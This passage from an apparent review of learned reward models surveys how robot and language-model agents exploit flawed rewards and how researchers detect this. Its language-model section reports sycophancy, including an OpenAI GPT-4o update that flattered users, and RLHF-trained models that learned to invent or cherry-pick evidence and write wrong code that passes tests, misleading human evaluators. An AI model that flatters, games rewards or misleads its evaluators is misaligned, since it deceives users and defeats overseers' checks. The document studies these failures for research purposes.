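Separating the two kinds of failure shows that Robometer's scores don't distinguish the drawers well, but a better AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures wouldn't necessarily prevent the side effect. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, every success outranks every failure, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, yet wrong-drawer failures still rise from 14% to 23% at $\tau = 0.5$. Across Luo and colleagues' experiments with the simpler drawer policy, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with this AUROC, compared with 0.80 with the gap between the average wrong-drawer score and the overall average.

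Robometer detected that a drawer had been opened but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. When the researchers scored the same videos with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. With "pick up the cup", all scores were close to zero. RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher when the instruction named the top drawer, though only slightly.

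This is surprising because Liang and colleagues included recordings of different tasks to stop Robometer from rewarding the wrong behaviour. In their own robot tests, Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward, which often gave top scores for picking up the wrong object. But a model can learn to distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup without learning to distinguish two drawers. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

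The results also qualify a finding by Lee and colleagues that, in simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of policies trained on it. On a physical robot, training with RoboReward raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. Both results concern task success, and a more accurate reward model may well improve that while still rewarding a rarer kind of failure.

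### A prediction about stacking cubes

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. They used a second task, in which a simulated robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube was also in the scene.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, half of which showed the correct cube being stacked and half the decoy. It usually picked a cube by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the correct cube. The researchers therefore compared the average scores of those two outcomes, rather than comparing the decoy's score with the average over all attempts.

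Robometer scored a stack higher when the cube started in the second of the two positions. With a decoy that was almost the same red as the correct cube, stacking the decoy from the second position scored 0.67, compared with 0.55 for stacking the correct cube from the first. The researchers predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in this arrangement but not in two others.

| Position and colour of the decoy | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before training | After training on Robometer |
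|---|---|---:|---:|
| Second position, near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| First position, near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Second position, near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct, with three training runs for each. In the first arrangement, training on true success removed the decoy stacks, so the final gap between the two rewards was 69 points. In the other two, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%.

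The third arrangement has the same near-red decoy in the same position as the first, but alternates it with a blue one. Robometer gave low scores to stacking the blue cube. Because the policy chose much the same position whichever colour the decoy was, training on the mixture moved it towards the correct cube in both cases. As in the earlier examples of task order, whether the agent kept a bad habit depended on what else it trained on.

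The rule's weak point is that someone has to decide which outcomes compete. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 over all attempts, so the version of the rule used for the drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues avoided this error by studying how the starting policy chose cubes. Anyone applying the rule to a new robot would need to do the same, which may be difficult when the policy has more than two obvious options.

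The evidence from training full policies also comes only from these two simulated tasks, and the physical tests cover only the drawers. According to the preprint, the researchers used several AI models for code, analysis and writing, and checked every result against the recorded attempts and simulator measurements.

### Putting the wrong drawer back

Weaker optimisation reduces the side effect only because the robot learns less. In runs from a different starting policy, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Another possible fix, subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", made the ranking worse because Robometer gave successes high scores under both instructions.

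Training a separate classifier to recognise successful attempts worked better. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's estimate raised success by 15.5 points from that second starting policy, without increasing wrong-drawer failures. The classifier alone did equally well, so Robometer added nothing measurable. The classifier also needed 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator, some of them from earlier policies that had trained on learned rewards.

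The main remedy changes the images that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the software restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames. It moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the images again. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, and the robot gets little credit for progress.

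This *re-rendered reward* gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes averaged 0.61. Training on it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had increased decoy stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

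On the physical robot, three policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 attempts, or 10.8%. This was 13.3 percentage points lower than the rate for policies trained on the original Robometer score (95% interval 3.3 to 23.3). The success rate was about the same, at 18.3%.

Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, made the robot much worse at the drawer task, and it succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts after training. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, another drawer moved more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly every success.

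The re-rendered reward needs no outcome labels or new reward model, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit its state. The experimenters also have to identify the objects that matter to the instruction. That is easy for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "tidy the table", which doesn't specify the objects the robot should move.

Resetting the other objects also prevents the reward model from penalising damage to them. A robot that pulled the upper drawer off its rails and then opened the middle one could still earn a high score, because the new images would show the upper drawer back in place.

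## How unintended effects are detected

Luo and colleagues could count wrong-drawer failures because their simulator recorded the position of every drawer. People who train an agent on human comparisons rarely have such a record, and held-out accuracy was a poor warning sign in most of the cases so far. Other checks differ mainly in whether they need only the reward model, recorded trajectories as well, or a newly trained policy.

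### Inspecting the reward model

A *saliency map* shows how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output. The simplest kind records how fast the output changes when each part changes slightly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied these maps to reward models. They trained the models directly on the true reward for an expert's moves, which is easier than learning from comparisons. Labelling mistakes therefore can't explain the faults they found.

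In the first test, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives an image from before each move and one from after it. Applying the true rule requires finding the goal in the first image and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. But the saliency map showed that the first image had little effect on the model's output.

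The researchers guessed that the model had learned a different rule, which gives a reward of 1 when no goal is visible in the second image and 0 when one is. The two rules give the same rewards in normal play, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. To test which rule the model had learned, the researchers made images that never occur in the game.

| Altered image | True reward | Learned reward |
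|---|---:|---:|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | a large negative number |

The guess was nearly right, but the model penalised each visible goal instead of rewarding the absence of goals. Michaud and colleagues then trained a policy on the learned reward in a grid with a goal in both corners. This reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. These values are wrong but still favour reaching a goal, and the policy earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward.

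The same reward would fail badly in a grid containing an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it, because the agent would go to that object and earn no true reward. A saliency map can therefore reveal a wrong rule, but it doesn't show whether a policy will behave badly because of it.

The Atari results were similar. In Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns points. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, so the model relied on the ball instead. Removing the score from Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it performed somewhat comparably to one trained with the score visible.

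Saliency maps can also make a serious fault look minor. In the spinning robot's reward model, joint speed seemed to matter little until Tien and colleagues also plotted how much each input varied during a run. Making that plot required a trained policy. An experimenter could instead feed extreme speeds into the reward model by hand, but would first have to suspect that speed was the problem.

### How a small average error can hide a bad reward

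Checks that use recorded trajectories usually average the reward model's errors over them. Suppose a robot should return to its charging dock, and the data contain 1,000 runs:

| How the run ends | Number of runs | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the dock | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Stalled on the way | 499 | 0 | 0 |
| Wedged behind a shelf | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is 3/1,000, or 0.003. Among pairs of runs with different true rewards, the model ranks 249,500 of 250,499 correctly, an accuracy of 99.6%.

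A policy that always returns to the dock has a true and a learned reward of 1. A policy that always wedges itself behind the shelf has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of 2, so training on the learned reward favours it. The average error under this second policy is 3, or 1,000 times the average error on the data, because the policy goes behind the shelf 1,000 times as often.

Reducing the average error may not help. The shelf beats the dock whenever its learned reward exceeds 1, so an average error just above 0.002 is enough if it all falls on the shelf run. If only one run in a million ended there, 0.000002 would be enough. No average error above zero is safe without some limit on how much more often the policy can reach a situation than the data do. If $K$ is the largest such ratio, then

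$$\text{average error under the policy} \le K \times \text{average error on the data}.$$

When a policy reaches something absent from the data, $K$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Penalties for moving away from a reference policy help limit this ratio if the labelled data come from a policy similar to the reference.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If experimenters know the true reward, they can compare it with the learned one directly, but not by subtracting one from the other, because rewards with very different values can have the same best policy. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does *potential shaping*, which assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each situation and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

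*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that neither kind of change affects. It has three steps.

1. Remove any shaping from each reward $R$ by calculating

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the situations $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are independent random draws.

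2. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, called the *coverage distribution*.

3. Convert the correlation into a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

A world with two rooms, X and Y, shows how the first step works. The true reward is always zero, future rewards are not discounted, and shaping adds 10 for moving from X to Y and subtracts 10 for moving back. The average reward for going to a random room is −5 from Y and 5 from X, and the average over both rooms is 0. For the move from X to Y, the formula gives 10 − 5 − 5 − 0 = 0, which is the true reward.

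Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the true return that an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|}{1-\gamma}\, D.$$

Here $\|R\|$ measures the size of the true reward, and $K$ is an upper bound on the ratio between how often either policy makes a move, at any time step, and how often the coverage distribution includes it. With $\|R\| = 1$, $K = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a distance below about 0.0006. If $K$ is 1,000, the distance must be 1,000 times smaller. The learned rewards in the paper's experiments had distances of several hundredths or more, so the theorem is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for certifying a particular reward model.

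A reward called Mirage was designed to show the dependence on coverage in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the agent's usual route, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance on random behaviour | Distance on expert behaviour | Distance on a mixture | True return of a policy trained on it |
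|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When rewards are compared on random or expert behaviour alone, the Mirage reward looks closer to the true reward than a learned reward that works well. Comparing them on a mixture of the two exposes Mirage, because the expert policy gets the agent past the wall and random actions then take it away from the goal. This comparison would not detect a mirage in a place that neither policy visits.

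Tien and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in reward models that nobody had designed to fail. They measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward both on its training data and on what the agent encountered during later training.

| Reward model | Distance on its training data | Distance on what the agent reached |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feeding robot, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
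| Feeding robot, some wrong labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both pairs, the model that was closer to the true reward on the training data was further from it on the agent's own behaviour. The differences for the feeding robot are small, and each figure averages only three runs. In one case, however, the usual measurement would have revealed the failure. When the feeding robot's reward model received no information about the food, its distance from the true reward was already 0.684 on the training data, compared with 0.165 for a model with full information.

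The second measurement is useful for diagnosis but not as an early warning. It requires a trained policy and the true reward, and anyone who has both can measure the policy's true return directly.

### DARD, STARC and newer measures

EPIC's first step pairs situations at random, so the reward model has to score impossible moves, such as a home robot being in the kitchen at one moment and the bedroom at the next. Nothing like this appears in the reward model's training data, so it may give such moves any score. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the next situations from a model of the environment instead.

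"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tested DARD, a measure of the distance between reward functions, on a version of the reaching task. Policies trained on a reward model that had learned from reward values averaged a return of 82, as good as training on the true reward. Policies trained on a model that had learned from preferences averaged 33. EPIC, another distance measure, wrongly placed the preference model closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182 for the other model. DARD ranked the two correctly, at 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the other. Both distances were computed on data from random behaviour.

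DARD requires an accurate model of the environment, and its result may not hold if the environment changes. It also works badly when all nearby moves have almost the same reward, which happens when a robot takes very small steps and its reward depends smoothly on distance. DARD removes the average reward of nearby moves, which in these cases leaves mostly noise.

A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that a reward is harmful. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can prove this for every possible environment. For example, if the next situation is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so even a completely wrong reward does no harm. In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) introduced a family of distances, also called STARC, that avoids this difficulty by measuring the distance for a particular environment.

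*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two properties that a distance between rewards can have. It is *sound* if a small distance guarantees a low worst-case loss, and *complete* if a low worst-case loss guarantees a small distance. A distance with both properties is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that STARC is the right way to compare rewards, because any other distance with both properties is within constant factors of it. In practice, a large factor makes the guarantee of low loss weak unless the distance is tiny.

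STARC's main drawback is the computation it requires. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) reports that the versions that best track worst-case loss need the expected future return from each situation. Calculating these returns can take as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances were meant to avoid.

Nyanhongo and colleagues address a different problem, that real data contain few of the moves EPIC needs. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's first step so that missing moves distort the result less. In tests that included StarCraft II and hospital data, SRRD was better than earlier distances for identifying when two rewards came from the same agent. These tests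 measured how similar rewards were, but not whether a reward would train a bad policy.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a score called TAC, which compares how two rewards rank a set of trajectories rather than individual moves. It uses this score because training policies in its environments would take too much computation. The paper argues that TAC takes account of the whole ranking, whereas training a policy tests only the trajectories at the top. Using the whole ranking helps in judging general agreement, but training pushes policies towards the top. In the charging-dock example, the true and learned rewards agree on almost every pair of runs but disagree about which run is best. The paper does specify that the trajectories should be numerous and diverse.

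All of these measures need something to compare the learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human labels. If the stand-in is within 0.10 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. But nobody can measure how far the stand-in is from the true reward without having the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also suggest training reward models by different methods and looking for groups that agree, since a shared result is more likely to be correct. This would not help with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp, because models trained on labels from the same camera would probably make the same mistake.

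### Training new agents on a finished reward model

The most direct test is to freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it. With the Atari reward models, this exposed loopholes that the original agent never used. Gleave and colleagues saw the same problem with two rewards learned from demonstrations in their maze. The policies trained alongside those rewards had true returns of about −5, but new policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27 and −31.

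McKinney, Krueger and colleagues call this a *relearning failure* in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), and they study what makes it worse. In HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, they varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. They kept the number of comparisons the same and used a program to supply the labels. For each amount of training, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model, giving 50 new agents.

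Original agents that trained for longer ran better, but new agents trained on their reward models ran worse. Judging each reward model by the agent that trained alongside it, as is usual, would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of clips was the cause. After 8 million steps of training, most of the clips showed good running. Few showed poor movement or the progress from poor to good, which the reward model must score when a new agent starts with random movements. The clips from the shorter runs covered the range from poor to good more evenly. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the researchers didn't change the mix of clips on its own. In a small grid world, training the original agent for longer had no significant effect.

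Another cause appeared in the grid world, which had two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents stayed there, so there were few clips of the outer room, and individual reward models sometimes gave very high scores to squares in it. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a return close to zero. When five reward models were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one model or five.

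Averaging the models' predictions helps when the models make different mistakes. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average of five errors has a standard deviation of 0.45. Across 1,000 equally good situations, the largest error falls from about 3.2 to 1.4, so it is less likely to exceed the true reward of the inner room. Averaging does not help if all the models make the same mistake, as they mostly did with the human-labelled drawer task.

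One objection to the test is that a reward model can be useful even if it cannot train a new agent. If the original policy works in its intended environment, developers can deploy it and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward. The distinction matters when developers want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or in another environment.

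A new agent can also fail because its training went wrong. Scoring both agents with the learned reward can help rule this out, as it did for the assistive robots.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward is right either. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A new agent will choose A and pass, but if A later becomes unavailable, the agent will choose C, the worst outcome. The test can also miss a fault by chance, even in the original environment. If one training run in five finds a loophole, a single new agent has an 80% chance of missing it, and ten agents have an 11% chance of all missing it.

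McKinney and colleagues' evidence comes from simple tasks. In HalfCheetah, the true reward is almost a weighted sum of its inputs. The researchers caution that averaging reward models or shortening the original agent's training may not help at a larger scale.

### Checks without a true reward

When researchers can't calculate the true return, they need another way to detect a new agent's failure. One sign is a large difference between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour in the reward model's training data. When Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model, their estimate of the KL divergence between the two rose from 4.7 to 45.7.

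The estimated divergence doesn't always rise with the severity of the failure. For the reaching robot with the largest dataset, it was slightly lower with some wrong labels (6.7) than with perfect labels (7.4). A policy that does better than everything in the data must also diverge from it, so a high divergence is a reason to watch the agent but isn't evidence that it has failed.

People can also compare the trained agent with a reference agent whose behaviour they already know. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this to repair handwritten rewards, but the same comparison can test a learned one. If the reward model scores the trained agent higher but people consistently prefer the reference agent, the reward model ranks the two agents incorrectly.

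This comparison can't reveal better behaviour that neither agent shows. The full version of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method therefore keeps a set of all policies that could still be the best, given the labels so far. If the usual pair would reveal too little, the method compares the two policies in the set whose behaviour differs most. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a limit on the method's total loss for small environments in which the true return is a weighted sum of known quantities. Keeping track of the set of policies would be much harder for a robot.

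The table compares the checks, including two from earlier sections that use labels on an optimiser's options before it chooses one.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it costs without a true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | Failure to learn the general pattern in the labels | Errors in rare situations | Some labels that can't be used for training |
| Saliency maps and altered inputs | Reliance on a false cue, such as a score display | Inputs that nobody thinks to test, and whether a policy will exploit the cue | Time from someone who understands the task |
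| EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD | Differences from the true reward on the moves they cover | For EPIC, DARD and SRRD, errors outside the data | A stand-in reward of unknown accuracy, plus a model of the environment for DARD and heavy computation for STARC |
| Ranking a planner's proposals | Poor discrimination between similar plans | Mistakes that the labeller and the reward model share | About 100 further comparisons |
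| Scoring the starting policy's attempts by outcome | Side effects that training is likely to increase | Behaviour that first appears during training | Outcome labels for several hundred attempts |
| Measuring divergence from the training data | A policy in unfamiliar situations | Loopholes within familiar behaviour | A training run, but no new labels |
| Training new agents | Loopholes that those agents find | Loopholes they don't find, and failures in other environments | Several training runs and people to judge the behaviour |
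| Comparing with a reference policy | A reward that ranks the two policies wrongly | Better behaviour that neither policy shows | A training run, a reference policy and new comparisons |

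## How the effects compare with those in language models

Developers train language models with much the same methods as those used in the experiments with robots and games, and some of the unwanted behaviour looks similar. Models trained this way have learned to write too much, to agree with mistaken users and to argue convincingly for wrong answers. These problems are often harder to detect than a spinning robot, because no simulator records whether advice was good.

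### One score for a whole answer

A control agent usually receives a learned reward at every step, so it can return to a rewarding state and collect the reward again, as the Atari agent did when it kept reaching for a key. A language model usually receives one score at the end of its answer. If the reward model overrates a flattering opening, the language model gets the extra reward only once per answer, although it can learn to flatter in every answer.

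Giving each answer a single score also removes the problem of the arbitrary constant, because adding 5 to every score changes every total by 5, however long the answer is. The problem would return for a language-model agent that received a learned score after each of many actions.

Unlike Christiano and colleagues' robots, a language model doesn't start preference training from a random policy. The training mostly changes how often the model does things it can already do.

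A language model that only answers questions has no physical surroundings to damage. A developer can sample a thousand answers to one prompt and discard all but one, whereas a robot that spills food can't undo the spill. This difference is smaller when a language model works as an agent that edits files or sends messages.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and optimised a language model against each one.

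Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward followed one curve for best-of-$n$ selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. It falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning.

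Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Random noise in the reward model doesn't necessarily explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a learned score 2 points above the mean then has, on average, a true score 1 point above the mean. Further optimisation would keep raising the true score, on average, by half as much as the learned score. Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mainly from distribution shift.

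Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward fell less under optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty, though widely used, did not raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy, so it had much the same effect as stopping the training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

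They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels in $k$ rounds. If each round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the gain rises by $\beta d \log k$, so ten rounds would add about $2.3\beta d$. They didn't test this prediction, but it fits the Atari results, where continued labelling limited reward hacking.

Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments stood in for the true reward. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. They used a labeller with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model,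 $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak true reward, while $M$ itself explained 57%. $\log M$ fitted nearly as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%.

All these experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its labeller, so they can't detect a gap between the labeller's choices and what people wanted. Gao and colleagues cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp as an example of what their set-up leaves out.

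### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when preference training increases it. The formula for the robot opening the wrong drawer applies here too, with two outcomes instead of three. Suppose the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ is twice as high among answers that endorse the user's mistake as among the rest. Training then raises the rate of endorsement from 50% to 67% in a model that starts at 50%, but only from 1% to 2% in one that starts at 1%. A starting policy that rarely endorses the mistake therefore limits the damage from a biased reward.

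Weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when labellers favour it in most comparisons. Suppose there are one agreeing answer and ten corrections. Labellers prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine dull corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is excellent, only 1% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer then scores 0.4 higher than each dull correction and 4.6 lower than the excellent one. On average, the corrections score about 0.1 higher than the agreeing answer, so weak optimisation makes agreement less likely.

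The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers then selected the highest-scoring of $N$ ordinary answers, sycophancy rose with $N$ on those prompts and fell on the others.

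They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent an increase, but don't test it. The penalty requires a program that detects agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

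Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but it did well in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, and OpenAI released it.

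The new reward and the A/B tests both relied on users' reactions, so flattery could have improved the results of both. However, this explanation is OpenAI's own diagnosis of an update that changed several things. A thumbs-up also rates one answer rather than comparing two, and it comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that prompt writers favour agreement more than independent labellers do, because they may believe the mistake in their own prompt, but this is also untested.

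### Longer answers

A reward model can learn to favour longer answers because they are often better in its training data. Gao and colleagues saw policies in related experiments write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. A policy can push length well beyond the range in the training data, as the spinning robot did with joint speed.

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) class length, agreement and tone as *shortcuts*, features that predict labels in the training data but not elsewhere. Their method penalises the reward model when its scores correlate with any shortcut on a list. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the method depends on someone listing the right features.

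Correcting for length alone may not prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the balance between KL divergence and performance, but overoptimisation remained and may have worsened. Smaller models and those held closer to the reference policy relied more on length.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with three, which roughly separated qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They rescaled each score so that none could dominate. After three passes through the training data, the resulting model had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% against reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. A model trained with a single score had a win rate of 41.9%, down from a higher rate earlier in training. The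 three-score model also wrote shorter answers. Because the judge was a language model, the result doesn't establish that people would have the same preferences.

### Answers that convince people without being right

Wrong answers can also become more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with people on two tasks where the researchers knew the right answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

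The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model trained on judgments of answers to this kind of question. The other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers approved before and after training |
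|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so almost none of the extra approval came from more correct answers. To compare models fairly, the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. During training, the question-answering models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

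The programming result is not evidence about a reward learned from preferences. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote programs that were less readable and often passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

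Lang and colleagues' account of the robot hand covers this case reasonably well. Approval corresponds to the apparent return and accuracy to the true return, so an increase in approval without an increase in accuracy means that overestimation rose relative to underestimation. However, the evaluators had the whole passage but lacked time. More time might have helped them, whereas watching the robot's video for longer could not have revealed the missing depth.

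### Judging after the outcome

A labeller who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that prediction. In its first statement about GPT-4o, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the labeller sees the outcome before judging the advice.

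In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a particular feature. Another language model plays the shopper and compares the service from two conversations. In one version, it makes the comparison immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first learns whether the product has the feature. True utility is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

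With immediate feedback, the simulated shopper's satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in each way.

| Labels used for training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Share who regretted their decision |
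|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. A simulated judge produced the training labels, so the study shows how people responded to the finished chatbots but not how well the method works with human labels.

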